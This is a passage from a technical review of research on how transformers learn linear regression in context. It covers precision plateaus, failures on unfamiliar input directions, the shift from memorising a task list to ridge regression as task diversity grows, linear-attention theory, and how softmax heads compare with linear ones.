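Liu and colleagues also tested precision, training transformers with up to 64 layers. An iterative solver should keep improving with more iterations until it reaches the limit of the computer's arithmetic, a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴ in the number format they used. At small depths, accuracy improved faster than with gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found. But results differed little between 32 and 64 layers, and the error levelled off at around 10⁻⁸.

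One possible cause is that transformers multiply imprecisely, since all of these algorithms need multiplication. Liu and colleagues prove that a single softmax attention head can't square its inputs exactly, so it can't multiply arbitrary numbers exactly. In practice, two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with an error of about 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers only reached an error of 10⁻⁶ on multiplication.

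The plateau is weaker evidence about the algorithm than the scaling test, because the training procedure also limits precision. Liu and colleagues trained networks made entirely of polynomial operations, which can multiply exactly, but with ordinary training they did no better than transformers. On a simpler task, Liu and colleagues traced the problem to random variation between the small batches of prompts used to compute updates. Once the error is tiny, this variation outweighs the signal that would reduce the error further. A network might therefore have learned an approximate solver that training never refined.

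### What happens when inputs point in new directions?

Hill and colleagues kept the usual size of the inputs but changed their directions. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type network on noiseless 20-dimensional problems with 40 examples, drawing all the training inputs from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested it on inputs from the same subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, and from the full space. Least squares solves all three kinds of problem, using 10 examples when the inputs lie in either subspace and 20 when they fill the full space.

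The transformer did well on the familiar subspace and badly on the orthogonal subspace and the full space. When Hill and colleagues blended the two subspaces, the error rose gradually as the inputs moved towards the orthogonal one.

Hill and colleagues projected the test inputs onto the training subspace and ran least squares on the result, with the original labels. The errors differed from the transformer's, so the network is not simply ignoring the unfamiliar part of each input and doing least squares on the rest.

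But this control doesn't rule out a problem in how the network reads its inputs. Pretraining doesn't train the network to read the missing directions, so its first layer may mix them arbitrarily with the directions it was trained on. Later layers could then run a correct least-squares procedure on the distorted inputs, even though the network as a whole wouldn't implement least squares.

In a companion experiment, Hill and colleagues restricted the task weights, rather than the inputs, to a subspace. The network again did badly on tasks outside the subspace, and they interpret both results the same way. I think the second result needs a different interpretation, because here the Bayes-optimal predictor would fail too. If every task weight vector in pretraining lies in a 10-dimensional subspace, the best strategy is to assume the next one does too. With this assumption, 10 examples are enough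 where ordinary least squares needs 20, but errors are large on tasks outside the subspace.

The transformers appear to have learned this strategy. Their errors levelled off after about as many examples as the training subspace had dimensions (5, 10 or 15). This result is evidence against ordinary least squares, but is expected from ridge regression with a prior fitted to the pretraining tasks.

Hill and colleagues also point out that, once there are more examples than dimensions, least squares has an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's, even on familiar inputs. This objection is weaker because, without noise, least squares has zero error apart from rounding, so any approximate solver looks bad by comparison. The gap Garg and colleagues measured at 40 examples was tiny.

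Transformers also fail when the scale of the inputs changes. Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs in a prompt by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression barely changed, while the transformer's error grew rapidly as the scale moved away from the pretraining scale. Training on a mixture of scales 1, 2 and 3 greatly reduced the problem. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity to scale.

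A varied training set can sometimes produce generalisation well beyond the training tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* trained GPT-2 models on functions built from a fixed set of basis functions. It reports that error grew with the angle between the training and test subspaces. When training mixed three families, each containing the multiples of one basis function, error was also low on combinations of the three. A Bayes-optimal predictor for that mixture would assign no probability to these combinations, so the networks had learned something more general than their training tasks required.

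Familiar and unfamiliar prompts also differ inside the network. For each prompt, Hill and colleagues collected the final-layer vectors and computed the main directions in which they varied. The top two directions were nearly identical across familiar prompts but changed from one unfamiliar prompt to the next. A statistical test based on these directions was designed to accept about 95% of familiar prompts. It accepted 94% of them and only 19% of prompts from the orthogonal subspace. The test might be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it reveals little about the algorithm because the final layer comes after most of the computation.

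### Why matching predictions don't identify an algorithm

The close agreement with ridge regression follows from low pretraining loss, whatever the network does internally. As shown earlier, a model's loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal loss by exactly the squared difference between its predictions and those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which in these experiments is ridge regression with the correct penalty. Any model with a low enough loss will therefore closely match ridge regression, even if it is a lookup table rather than a transformer.

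The table of penalties illustrates this. If each network is close to its own Bayes-optimal predictor, its distance from ridge regression with some other penalty is roughly the distance between two ridge solutions, so swapping the two penalties should make little difference. The two entries for least squares and λ = 4/9 are 413 and 483, and those for λ = 1/4 and λ = 4/9 are 68 and 75. One could predict the general pattern from the ridge formula without training a network, but the experiment also shows that training reaches a loss this low, which the theory of full transformers doesn't guarantee.

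Agreement on familiar prompts can be weak evidence of how a model works, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They trained a three-layer linear attention model, and a network that uses gated convolutions in place of attention, to output the gradient of a least-squares problem, with the true gradient as the target. With a special training procedure, both reached an average squared error of about 10⁻¹³ on the training distribution. Both also solved familiar problems accurately when their outputs replaced the gradient in gradient descent.

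On problems with larger labels, the convolutional model's error grew 10,000 times less than an ordinary transformer's. The linear attention model did almost as badly as the transformer, and its iterates eventually diverged. Although it had been explicitly trained on gradients to nearly the full precision of the computer, it had not learned to compute the gradient in general.

To tell apart algorithms that agree on the training distribution, one has to test them where they disagree. A network that fails such a test does not carry out the algorithm on every prompt, but it may still do so on familiar ones. Finding out requires evidence from inside the network. For a single linear layer, von Oswald and colleagues could compare the weights directly with a construction. In a full transformer, one could instead change a hidden quantity and see whether the prediction changes as the algorithm requires.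 If the network does ridge regression, doubling its internal copy of Xᵀy should double the prediction, and altering its copy of XᵀX should change the prediction in line with the inverse in the ridge formula.

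## When does training produce ridge regression instead of memorised tasks?

The full transformers that matched ridge regression were pretrained on prompts that each had new task weights. If the prompts instead reuse a fixed list of M weight vectors, ridge regression is no longer the best predictor for the pretraining data, and a network can lower its loss by memorising the list. Full transformers do this when the list is short, but when it is long enough they still learn something close to ridge regression.

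### Two optimal predictors

The best estimate of the task weights is still their average given the context. For weights drawn afresh from a standard Gaussian, that is the ridge solution, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy. For weights drawn with equal probability from a list w₁, …, w_M, it is a weighted average of the list:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖Xwᵢ − y‖² / 2σ²)

The weights pᵢ sum to one, and a vector gets more weight the better it fits the context labels. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE.

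Suppose the inputs have one dimension, the list contains the slopes 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. The test task has a slope of 2.2, which is not on the list, and every context example happens to be (1, 2.2):

| Examples | dMMSE slope | Ridge slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.10 |

On an unlisted task, dMMSE puts more weight on the wrong slope as examples are added, while ridge regression approaches the right one. On a listed task, dMMSE is better. After one example (1, 3) from the task with slope 3, it already gives 3.00, while ridge regression gives 2.40.

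### The threshold in full transformers

Raventós and colleagues trained 8-layer GPT-2-type networks on their 8-dimensional problem, using lists of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks. They trained each network on 128 million prompts. Each prompt had new inputs and noise, so only the task weights repeated.

With up to about 64 tasks in the training list, the networks performed like dMMSE, nearly optimally on listed tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists, their errors moved towards those of ridge regression on both listed and new tasks. dMMSE also approaches ridge regression as the list grows and better represents the Gaussian, but the networks did so with far fewer tasks.

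A longer list also means fewer prompts per task, so the networks might have had too little data to memorise the tasks. To test this, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks, M, fixed and doubled or quadrupled the number of prompts by increasing the batch size. The extra data made the predictions less like ridge regression for lists of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, but more like it for lists of 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, even on listed tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold. The researchers infer that the change from memorisation to ridge regression would become a sharp transition with unlimited prompts per task.

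For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible pretraining loss, but at the threshold it is still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The networks above the threshold therefore generalise to new tasks because they do not fully minimise their pretraining loss.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks do well on new tasks because they memorise the list of training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each vector in dMMSE's list with a small Gaussian cloud and tuned the cloud's width for the best performance on new tasks. The networks still did better than this blurred version of dMMSE.

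Storage alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. A list of 16,384 vectors with 8 entries each contains about 131,000 numbers, and the GPT-2-type network has roughly 1.6 million weights. But computing dMMSE also requires comparing the context with every vector, which may be harder than storing them. Capacity does matter in small networks. A 4-layer version had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and making it deeper or wider raised that threshold, but widening the 8-layer network had no effect. Weight decay, which penalises large network weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

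The threshold rose only moderately with dimension, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to about 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. This is consistent with linear growth, but three points, tested only at powers of two, can't establish it. By contrast, dMMSE works on new tasks only if its list of training tasks covers the space of possible tasks, and the number needed to do so grows exponentially with dimension.

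Networks above the threshold learn the best predictor for the distribution the listed weights were drawn from, which need not be ridge regression. When the weights came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal, the networks approached the optimal predictor instead.

### Ridge regression as a passing stage

Below the threshold, a network can match ridge regression for a while and then move away from it as training continues. In the 4-layer networks of Raventós and colleagues, the distance from ridge regression first fell, then rose as the network approached dMMSE. The training step at which it began to rise scaled as roughly M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed the rise by about 40%. This pattern held for up to 1,024 tasks. With more tasks, the distance was still falling after 2 million steps.

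Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this drift in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, following a shorter analysis by Panwar and colleagues. They trained 2-layer transformers in 8 dimensions with noise variance 0.125. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near dMMSE, those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards ridge regression's error and then rose to dMMSE's.

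They also recorded every network's predictions throughout training and computed the main directions in which these varied. The second direction lined up with the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression, although neither predictor had entered the calculation. Plotted this way, networks with few tasks headed straight for dMMSE, and those with more tasks took an increasingly wide detour past ridge regression. (The two plotted directions captured only 27.5% of the variation.)

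Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution after N training samples is approximately the one with the smallest

N × loss + c × log N

where c measures the solution's complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution with a slightly higher loss wins early and a complex, more accurate one wins later. If the losses differ by 0.01 and the complexities by 50, the switch comes at about 55,000 samples. Halve the loss difference and it comes at about 117,000.

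A longer task list should delay the switch because dMMSE's advantage in loss shrinks and its complexity grows. Carroll and colleagues confirmed that the advantage shrinks by calculating the losses. To test whether complexity grows, they estimated c from how quickly the loss rises when one perturbs a trained network's weights. The estimates for memorising networks rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at around the list sizes where the detour began. However, they levelled off above 32 tasks, whereas they should keep growing if the explanation is right.

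The trade-off is a plausible account of the order of events below the threshold, but it also doesn't explain why there is a threshold. According to the formula, dMMSE should always be favoured eventually, but networks above the threshold stayed near ridge regression until training ended. Carroll and colleagues leave this open, and list limited capacity, too little training, and differences between gradient descent and Bayesian inference among the possible reasons.

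The two sets of experiments also found very different thresholds, a few hundred tasks in one and more than 16,000 in the other, with the same dimension and context length. Carroll and colleagues looked at where training ended, while Raventós and colleagues looked at the effect of adding data. Even with these different criteria, the threshold clearly depends on the network and its training as well as on the regression problem.

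### What a linear layer memorises

A single linear attention layer can no more compute dMMSE, which needs exponentials as well as division, than it can compute ridge regression. What the layer can store about a list of tasks is the average of their outer products,

R = (1/M) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

which records how much weight the tasks put on each direction. For standard Gaussian inputs and a layer that uses only Xᵀy, the averaging argument that gave the preconditioner for unequal input variances now gives ŵ = AXᵀy/n, with

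A = R ( ((n+1)/n) R + ((tr R + σ²)/n) I )⁻¹

With two dimensions, 10 noiseless examples and a list containing only the task (2, 0), A keeps 83% of the first weight and none of the second. The layer's average estimate is then (4.2, 0) for the new task (5, 0) and (0, 0) for the new task (0, 5). dMMSE would give (2, 0) for both. So the layer has memorised the direction of the listed task but not the task itself.

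The list therefore needs at least d tasks, because a shorter one leaves some directions with no weight. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) develops an exact theory of this in the limit where the dimension d goes to infinity along with the number of examples n, the number of distinct tasks M, and the number of pretraining prompts P. For the problem to be neither trivial nor impossible, n and M must grow in proportion to d, and P in proportion to d². The context needs enough examples to determine d unknown weights, the list needs enough tasks to show how they spread across d directions, and pretraining needs enough prompts to determine the roughly d² numbers in the layer's weights.

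They measure memorisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on listed ones. With long contexts, many prompts and no label noise, the gap as a share of the signal variance is

1 − M/d for M < d, and 0 for M > d

This is the share of a random new task that lies outside the directions covered by the list. With 60 tasks in 100 dimensions, it is 40%. Label noise of variance ρ, for signals of variance 1, multiplies the gap by 1 + ρnd/((1 + ρ)P). (The paper prints the ratio nd/P upside down, but its full error formula gives this version.)

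With contexts of realistic length, the linear layer's gap shrinks in proportion to d/M once M is large, though it doesn't vanish at M = d. Lu, Letey and colleagues argue in *In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, a workshop version of the same work, that the gap for dMMSE shrinks only as (M/d)^(−2/d). To halve its gap in 100 dimensions, dMMSE would need 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many tasks, while the linear layer would need twice as many.

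### How many prompts does the layer need?

Repeating a few tasks doesn't reduce the number of prompts required, because the layer still has about d² weights to learn. If training has no regularisation, the error can even rise as prompts are added. With very long contexts, many tasks and ρ = 0.01, the formulas of Lu and colleagues give these errors on new tasks, including the noise:

| P/d² | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
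|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

This pattern is called double descent. With fewer than d² prompts, the layer can fit every training label exactly. At about d² prompts, only one exact fit remains, and it needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. With more prompts, an exact fit is impossible, and the noise starts to average out. A penalty on the layer's weights flattens the peak.

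Longer contexts can also increase an unregularised layer's error on new tasks. With fewer than d pretraining tasks and more than d² prompts, this error grows without limit as the context gets longer. In a long pretraining context, Xᵀy lies almost entirely in the span of the pretraining tasks, so the data barely constrain the weights that act on components outside it. A new task does have such a component, and the layer multiplies it by these poorly determined weights.

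Wu and colleagues study the case where every prompt has a new task. Their d²/T bound for equal input variances is the worst case. When the variances fall off quickly, the number of tasks needed depends on how many directions have substantial variance rather than the full dimension. In simulations where each input variance was half the previous one, the error after 100,000 tasks hardly changed between 10 and 100 dimensions, although the number of weights in the layer rose from 100 to 10,000.

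The result that the optimal layer matches tuned ridge regression up to a constant factor assumes that the signal variance is at most a constant multiple of the noise variance, and that test prompts are about as long as pretraining prompts. With shorter test prompts, the layer does worse than tuned ridge regression. If the input variances fall as i^(−a), a layer pretrained on prompts of n examples and tested on prompts of m examples has an error larger by a factor of about (n/m)^(1/a). With a = 2, pretraining on 400 examples per prompt and testing on 100 roughly doubles the error.

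*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) examines how the layer reaches its final weights. Bai and Huang merge the layer's matrices so that its prediction is linear in the trainable weights, which makes the loss quadratic. Gradient flow then has an exact solution for any particular training set. The weights approach their final values exponentially, at a separate rate along each eigenvector of the loss's curvature matrix. Unlike the theory of Lu and colleagues, this solution works for finite dimensions and numbers of prompts.

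In 10 dimensions with 100 noiseless examples per prompt, training on 10 prompts brought the training error close to zero while the test error rose. With 100 prompts, the test error fell throughout training. Bai and Huang describe this as a change from memorisation to generalisation, but not a phase transition in the strict sense, which would require infinite size. Every prompt has its own task, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, so the results can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more prompts.

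### When test tasks differ from pretraining tasks

So far, new tasks have come from the same Gaussian as the list. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, let pretraining and test tasks have different covariances. Suppose pretraining tasks in two dimensions have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, with a long list and 10 noiseless examples. According to the formula for A, the layer then recovers on average 83% of the first weight but only 32% of the second, so it does much worse on test tasks along the second direction than on those along the first.

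Letey and colleagues derive the exact error in high dimensions as the sum of two parts. For test tasks of a given overall size, only one part, the misalignment error, depends on which directions those tasks use. It is large when test tasks put their weight on directions that were weak in pretraining. It also depends on how well a finite list of pretraining tasks and finite contexts reveal the pretraining covariance.

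A longer list therefore doesn't always help. When the test tasks match the pretraining distribution, the error falls steadily as M grows. When the test tasks lie along weak directions, the error can fall and then rise, or rise throughout.

The test distribution is also not always the best one to pretrain on. In one example, the task variances fall off as a power of their rank. With few distinct tasks, the error was lower when the pretraining tasks were somewhat more concentrated on the leading directions than the test tasks, because the layer learned a few important directions well instead of many badly. Too much concentration made the error worse, and the advantage faded as the number of distinct tasks, M, grew.

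### How much of this carries over to full transformers?

Task diversity is the strongest example so far of linear-attention theory applying to full transformers, because some of the theory's predictions came before the experiments that confirmed them.

Lu and colleagues derived the double-descent peak for linear attention, then trained networks with softmax attention in d = 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, some with two or three blocks that included MLPs. The error peaked in these networks too, and the number of prompts at the peak grew roughly as d². The linear model predicted this behavior successfully, but the result may depend little on the details of attention. If a network's width grows in proportion to d, its number of weights grows as d², so counting weights would predict the same exponent.

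The misalignment error is more specific to the theory. Letey and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs on many different task covariances. The rank correlation between the misalignment error and the network's actual error was 0.99, where 1 means they order the test distributions identically. A much simpler measure, the trace of the test covariance times the inverse of the pretraining covariance, reached 0.96. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from the idea that directions rare in pretraining are hard at test time. Their finding about concentrated pretraining is still supported only by the linear model.

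Wu and colleagues checked their result on a three-layer transformer in 20 dimensions. As the theory predicts, the transformer's error approached that of ridge regression as the number of pretraining tasks grew, but the experiment didn't test the predicted rates.

Raventós and colleagues first found the transition from memorising to generalising in full transformers, in 2023, and Lu and colleagues later set out to explain it. Lu and colleagues also tested softmax networks with MLPs and found that the gap between new and listed tasks fell much faster than it did for dMMSE. The curves for different dimensions lined up when plotted against M/d, which supports the roughly linear growth with d that Raventós and colleagues had seen.

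In d = 8 dimensions, the linear theory predicts the transition at 8 tasks, but Raventós and colleagues found it at about 2,000 times that number in their networks. These networks were trained on 2 million times d² prompts, far outside the regime of the theory, and they could memorise individual tasks, which a linear layer can't do. The threshold may grow in proportion to d in both the theory and the experiments, but for different reasons.

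The single-layer theory also doesn't explain the drift from ridge regression to dMMSE. The test error of Bai and Huang's layer rises during training on 10 prompts, but only because the layer is fitting more weights than those prompts can determine. The layer can't compute either predictor, so it can't move from one to the other.

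## What changes when the softmax is put back?

A softmax attention layer with two heads and small attention scores can take almost the same gradient step as a linear one. Two-head layers trained on linear regression learn this solution. A layer with one head instead learns to average the context labels, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar to the query. This averaging hurts performance on some tasks, but on others it does better than linear attention can.

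### Small scores and a pair of heads

Let sᵢ = xᵢ · xₙ₊₁ be the score of context example i, and multiply every score by a small number γ. Since exp(γsᵢ) is about 1 + γsᵢ, the softmax weights are approximately

aᵢ ≈ (1/n)(1 + γ(sᵢ − s̄))

where s̄ is the average score. If the values are the labels, the head outputs

ȳ + γ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

The sum is what linear attention would compute after subtracting the average context input from every xᵢ. The mean label ȳ is unwanted here because it does not depend on the query. It is also large compared with the useful term, which carries a factor of γ. To offset that factor, the output weights have to multiply everything by about 1/γ, which magnifies ȳ too.

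A second head can remove ȳ. If its scores are multiplied by −γ, it outputs approximately ȳ minus the same useful term. Subtracting its output from the first head's cancels ȳ and doubles the useful term. The subtraction also cancels the γ² terms that the approximation left out.

For example, suppose the inputs are 2, 0 and −1 and the slope is 3, so the labels are 6, 0 and −3. For a query of 1, linear attention with a step size of 1 predicts (12 + 0 + 3)/3 = 5, or 4.67 if it centres the inputs first. With γ = 0.1, one softmax head outputs 1.476, of which 1 is the mean label, and its partner head outputs 0.546. Five times the difference is 4.65, very close to the 4.67 from the centred gradient step. A single head scaled up tenfold would predict 14.76.

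Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) report in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* that, in experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a softmax transformer needed two heads to match the performance of one linear head. Ahn, Yun and colleagues also compared three-layer networks on regression, and the linear network's loss fell much faster than the softmax network's.

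With a ReLU in place of the softmax, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone, the cancellation is exact:

relu(s) − relu(−s) = s

Two ReLU heads therefore equal one linear head for scores of any size. *Transformers as Statisticians*, by Bai, Chen and colleagues, proves that ReLU attention can implement in-context learning algorithms, as does the paper in which Ahn, Cheng and colleagues derived the optimal preconditioner.

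A single ReLU head can also take a gradient step, but a noisier one. Since relu(s) is half of s + |s|, the head adds labels weighted by |s|, a sum that averages to zero over contexts but varies from one to the next. For standard Gaussian inputs and task weights and no label noise, repeating the earlier calculation for a linear head gives a missed share of the signal of

(2d + 3)/(n + 2d + 3)

in place of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). With 20 dimensions and 40 examples that is 52% instead of 34%, so the ReLU head with 40 examples does about as well as the linear head with 20.

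### What trained softmax heads learn

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single softmax layers from ordinary random starting weights. Their prompts had 40 examples in 5 dimensions, with signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. In every trained head, the part of the key–query product that acts on the inputs became a multiple ω of the identity matrix, and the head's output became a multiple μ of its weighted average of the labels. Two numbers therefore describe each head:

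| Model | ω | μ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads, positive head | 0.13 | 3.50 |
| Two heads, negative head | −0.13 | −3.50 |

In a four-head model, one head was positive, two were negative and shared the opposite role, and the fourth shrank to nearly zero. The four-head model's predictions were almost the same as the two-head model's.

The trained pair is the construction with small scores. Its effective step size, 2ωμ, is 0.89, close to the 0.86 that Wu and colleagues' formula gives for the optimal linear layer on the same problem. This evidence is unusually good because it comes from the weights as well as the predictions, and because the network learned to use two signs without being required to.

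Why doesn't a single head use small scores as well? Small scores magnify the mean label, but large scores put most of the weight on a few examples. For standard Gaussian inputs and a query of typical length, the average is about as noisy as one over n·exp(−dω²) equally weighted examples. He and colleagues derive an approximate loss that contains both effects. With the best μ, it implies that one head misses a share r/(1 + r) of the signal, where

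r = (1 + σ²) exp(dω²) / (nω²)

This is smallest at ω = 1/√d, where r = e(1 + σ²)d/n. A pair of heads with tiny scores gets r = (1 + σ²)d/n, so a single head needs about 2.7 (e) times as many examples to reach the same r. For the experiment, the formulas predict a missed share of 27% with one head and 12% with two. They also predict ω = 0.45 for one head, which is fairly close to the trained value.

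Ridge regression would miss only about 1.4%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the two softmax heads as nearly Bayes-optimal "up to proportional factor". That comparison adds the unavoidable label noise to both errors, which makes them 0.22 and 0.11, a ratio of about 1.9. The guaranteed bound on this ratio grows without limit as the noise variance falls to zero. The two softmax heads, like one linear head, take only a single gradient step.

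The theory also doesn't prove that the pair is the best softmax layer. He and colleagues minimise the approximate loss only among models whose heads all have the same score scale and include both signs. Among these models, the loss keeps falling as the scores shrink towards zero, but the trained scores stopped at 0.13. He and colleagues attribute this to slow training along a long, nearly flat valley in the loss.

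When the inputs are correlated, the two heads use a general positive definite matrix instead of the identity, still with opposite signs. Together, they take a preconditioned step, as a linear layer does.

### Normalisation and longer prompts

He and colleagues trained attention layers on prompts of 40 examples. Their softmax layers kept improving as test prompts grew to 100 examples, while a linear layer got worse beyond 40. The difference comes from the divisor, though they present it as an advantage of softmax. Softmax adjusts its divisor to the prompt length, but their linear layer always divides by 40, so with 80 examples it sums twice as many terms and its predictions are about twice as large. Zhang and colleagues let the divisor change with prompt length, and their linear layer improves with longer test prompts.

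The exponential does not matter much here either. The researchers replaced exp(s) with 1 + Cs, (1 + Cs)² and 1 + tanh(s), still dividing by the sum over the context. Two-head models again learned opposite signs, their effective step sizes were between 0.88 and 1.01, and they too handled longer prompts. These functions all have a positive value and a positive slope at zero, and all are normalised.

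### One head for each task

*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies labels with several coordinates, each a separate linear regression on its own block of input directions. Under gradient flow, each head first slowly develops a slight preference for one task. These preferences grow because a head's scores rise faster when its output weight is larger, and larger scores raise the output weight in turn. The loss then drops suddenly as one head takes over each task.

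Each winning head converges to the single-head solution, with a score scale of 1/√dᵢ for a task with dᵢ input directions. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are as many heads as tasks, and the tasks have equal size and noise, the error is within a constant factor of the best possible. A single head serving all H tasks would have about H times the error.

There are no pairs of opposite heads in this theorem because the key and query weights start equal and the equations for the flow keep them equal. The score scale in each direction is then a square, so it can never become negative. The random starting weights used by He and colleagues have no such restriction. The theorem also assumes standard Gaussian inputs, weights already aligned with the directions of the tasks, and large n and d in a fixed proportion. It proves convergence for multi-head softmax attention under these assumptions,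 but it doesn't show which solution an ordinary random start will reach.

### Long prompts of Gaussian tokens

For Gaussian tokens the scores don't have to be small if the prompt is long enough. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, build on an exact result for prompts of infinite length. Suppose the tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ. A softmax head with key, query and value matrices K, Q and V then returns, for a query token z,

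Vm + VΓKᵀQz

When the tokens are Gaussian, their softmax average is an affine function of z, meaning a linear function plus a constant. If u = KᵀQz, a token t has the score u · t, and the softmax average of the tokens is the gradient of log E[exp(u · t)] with respect to u. For a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ, that logarithm is u · m + ½uᵀΓu, and its gradient is m + Γu. This derivation does not approximate the exponential.

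In the regression task, the tokens (xᵢ, yᵢ) are jointly Gaussian once w* is fixed, with mean zero. If the head reads scores from the inputs through a matrix B and copies labels as values, its prediction is

w*ᵀCBxₙ₊₁

where C is the covariance of the inputs. Choosing B = C⁻¹ gives the correct answer, and one head is enough because the mean label of an infinite prompt is zero.

The Gaussian assumption matters even with infinitely many examples. If one-dimensional inputs are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the softmax average of the inputs is coth(u) − 1/u, which levels off toward 1 as u grows. It is 0.31 at u = 1 and 0.67 at u = 3, whereas a linear response with the same value at u = 1 would reach 0.94 at u = 3.

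### How long is long enough?

Real prompts are finite, so Boursier and Boyer bound the distance between the finite and infinite versions of the layer. For independent, centred tokens whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian of scale σ ≥ 1, the expected squared difference is at most

c₁σ⁶ ln(L) / L^(c₂/σ²)

where L is the number of tokens and c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the attention weights. The exponent gets small when the tokens are widely spread. Ignoring the logarithm, an exponent of 0.5 means that cutting the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many tokens, and an exponent of 0.1 means that it takes ten billion times as many. This is only an upper bound, and actual convergence can be faster. Boursier and Boyer prove similar bounds for the gradients, which they need for results on training.

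Their main theorem says that, under mild conditions, gradient flow on sufficiently long prompts ends with a loss at most ε above the loss it would reach on infinite prompts. The proof shows that the two training paths stay close until the infinite-prompt path is near its end. After that, gradient flow can only lower the loss further. For regression, the infinite-prompt problem is the same as for linear attention, so the convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues carries over, including for inputs with unequal variances, but it still requires their special starting weights.

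The theorem doesn't establish how many tokens are enough, and the number could be very large in high dimensions. For standard Gaussian inputs, the limiting weights multiply the scores by ω = d^(−1/4). This factor doesn't matter in linear attention, because a larger output weight can make up for smaller scores. With softmax, it determines how unevenly the head weights the examples. Here exp(dω²) equals exp(√d), so the effective number of examples is n divided by about 9 in 5 dimensions and by about 88 in 20. Forty examples in 20 dimensions would count as less than one. Training a softmax layer on short prompts will produce smaller scores, but the resulting solution isn't the one the theorem describes.

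In experiments with a single head on the problem that He and colleagues used, Boursier and Boyer found that normalised linear attention had a lower error than softmax at every prompt length they tried. The gap narrowed as prompts got longer, and both errors approached the label noise.

None of this makes softmax attention more like ridge regression in any useful sense. The theorem's limit is Bayes-optimal, but with unlimited examples a preconditioned gradient step gives the same answer as ridge regression.

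### When the head learns a window

Large scores make softmax attention favour the context points closest to the query. Mokhtari, Liam Collins and their co-authors work out how large the scores should be when tasks share only their smoothness and noise level. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant K, the maximum rate at which the label can change with the input.

For inputs on the unit sphere, a head that multiplies its scores by ω gives each example a weight proportional to exp(−ω‖xᵢ − xₙ₊₁‖²/2). It therefore averages labels mostly within a distance of about 1/√ω from the query. A wide window takes in labels that differ from the query's, while a narrow one contains too few examples to average out the noise. Across the window, the function can change by about K/√ω, which adds a squared error of up to about K²/ω. The window contains roughly n/ω^(d/2) examples, so label noise adds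 about σ²ω^(d/2)/n. The sum is smallest when ω is proportional to

(nK²/σ²)^(2/(d+2))

In 5 dimensions, raising the noise variance a hundredfold lowers this ω by a factor of 3.7 and makes the window 1.9 times as wide. For tasks with an intercept and one slope on each side of a dividing plane, the theorem proves only that the optimal ω lies between the powers 1/(d + 2) and 2/(d + 2) of the same ratio, up to constants.

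Training produced effects in the same direction. The learned scores grew for less smooth functions and longer contexts, and shrank for noisier labels. More surprisingly, the heads learned almost nothing about the tasks except the window. Heads pretrained on linear functions with an intercept did well on cosine functions of the same smoothness, while heads pretrained on cosines ten times smoother or rougher did badly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the heads had learned to fit a linear model.

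Mokhtari and co-authors also prove that linear attention's error on the two-slope tasks stays proportional to K², however many examples the model gets. This is because a linear layer's prediction changes sign when the query does, so the layer can't represent an intercept or any other part of the function that is equal at x and −x. The bound doesn't apply to purely linear tasks, which have no such part.

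Softmax attention can also learn to ignore input directions that don't affect the labels. If every task's weights lie in one low-dimensional subspace, the best key–query matrix projects the inputs onto that subspace before comparing them. The proof covers only symmetric matrices of limited size, with either noiseless labels or contexts of just two examples. A linear layer stores similar information in its preconditioner.

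### When one token holds the answer

The clearest advantage for softmax appears in a retrieval problem. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) study sequences in which the label depends on a single token at an unknown position. One hidden direction helps identify the relevant token, and another determines the label from it. Both directions are the same in every sequence, so the network learns them in training. The prompt contains no labelled examples, so this regression problem is not in-context in the sense used so far.

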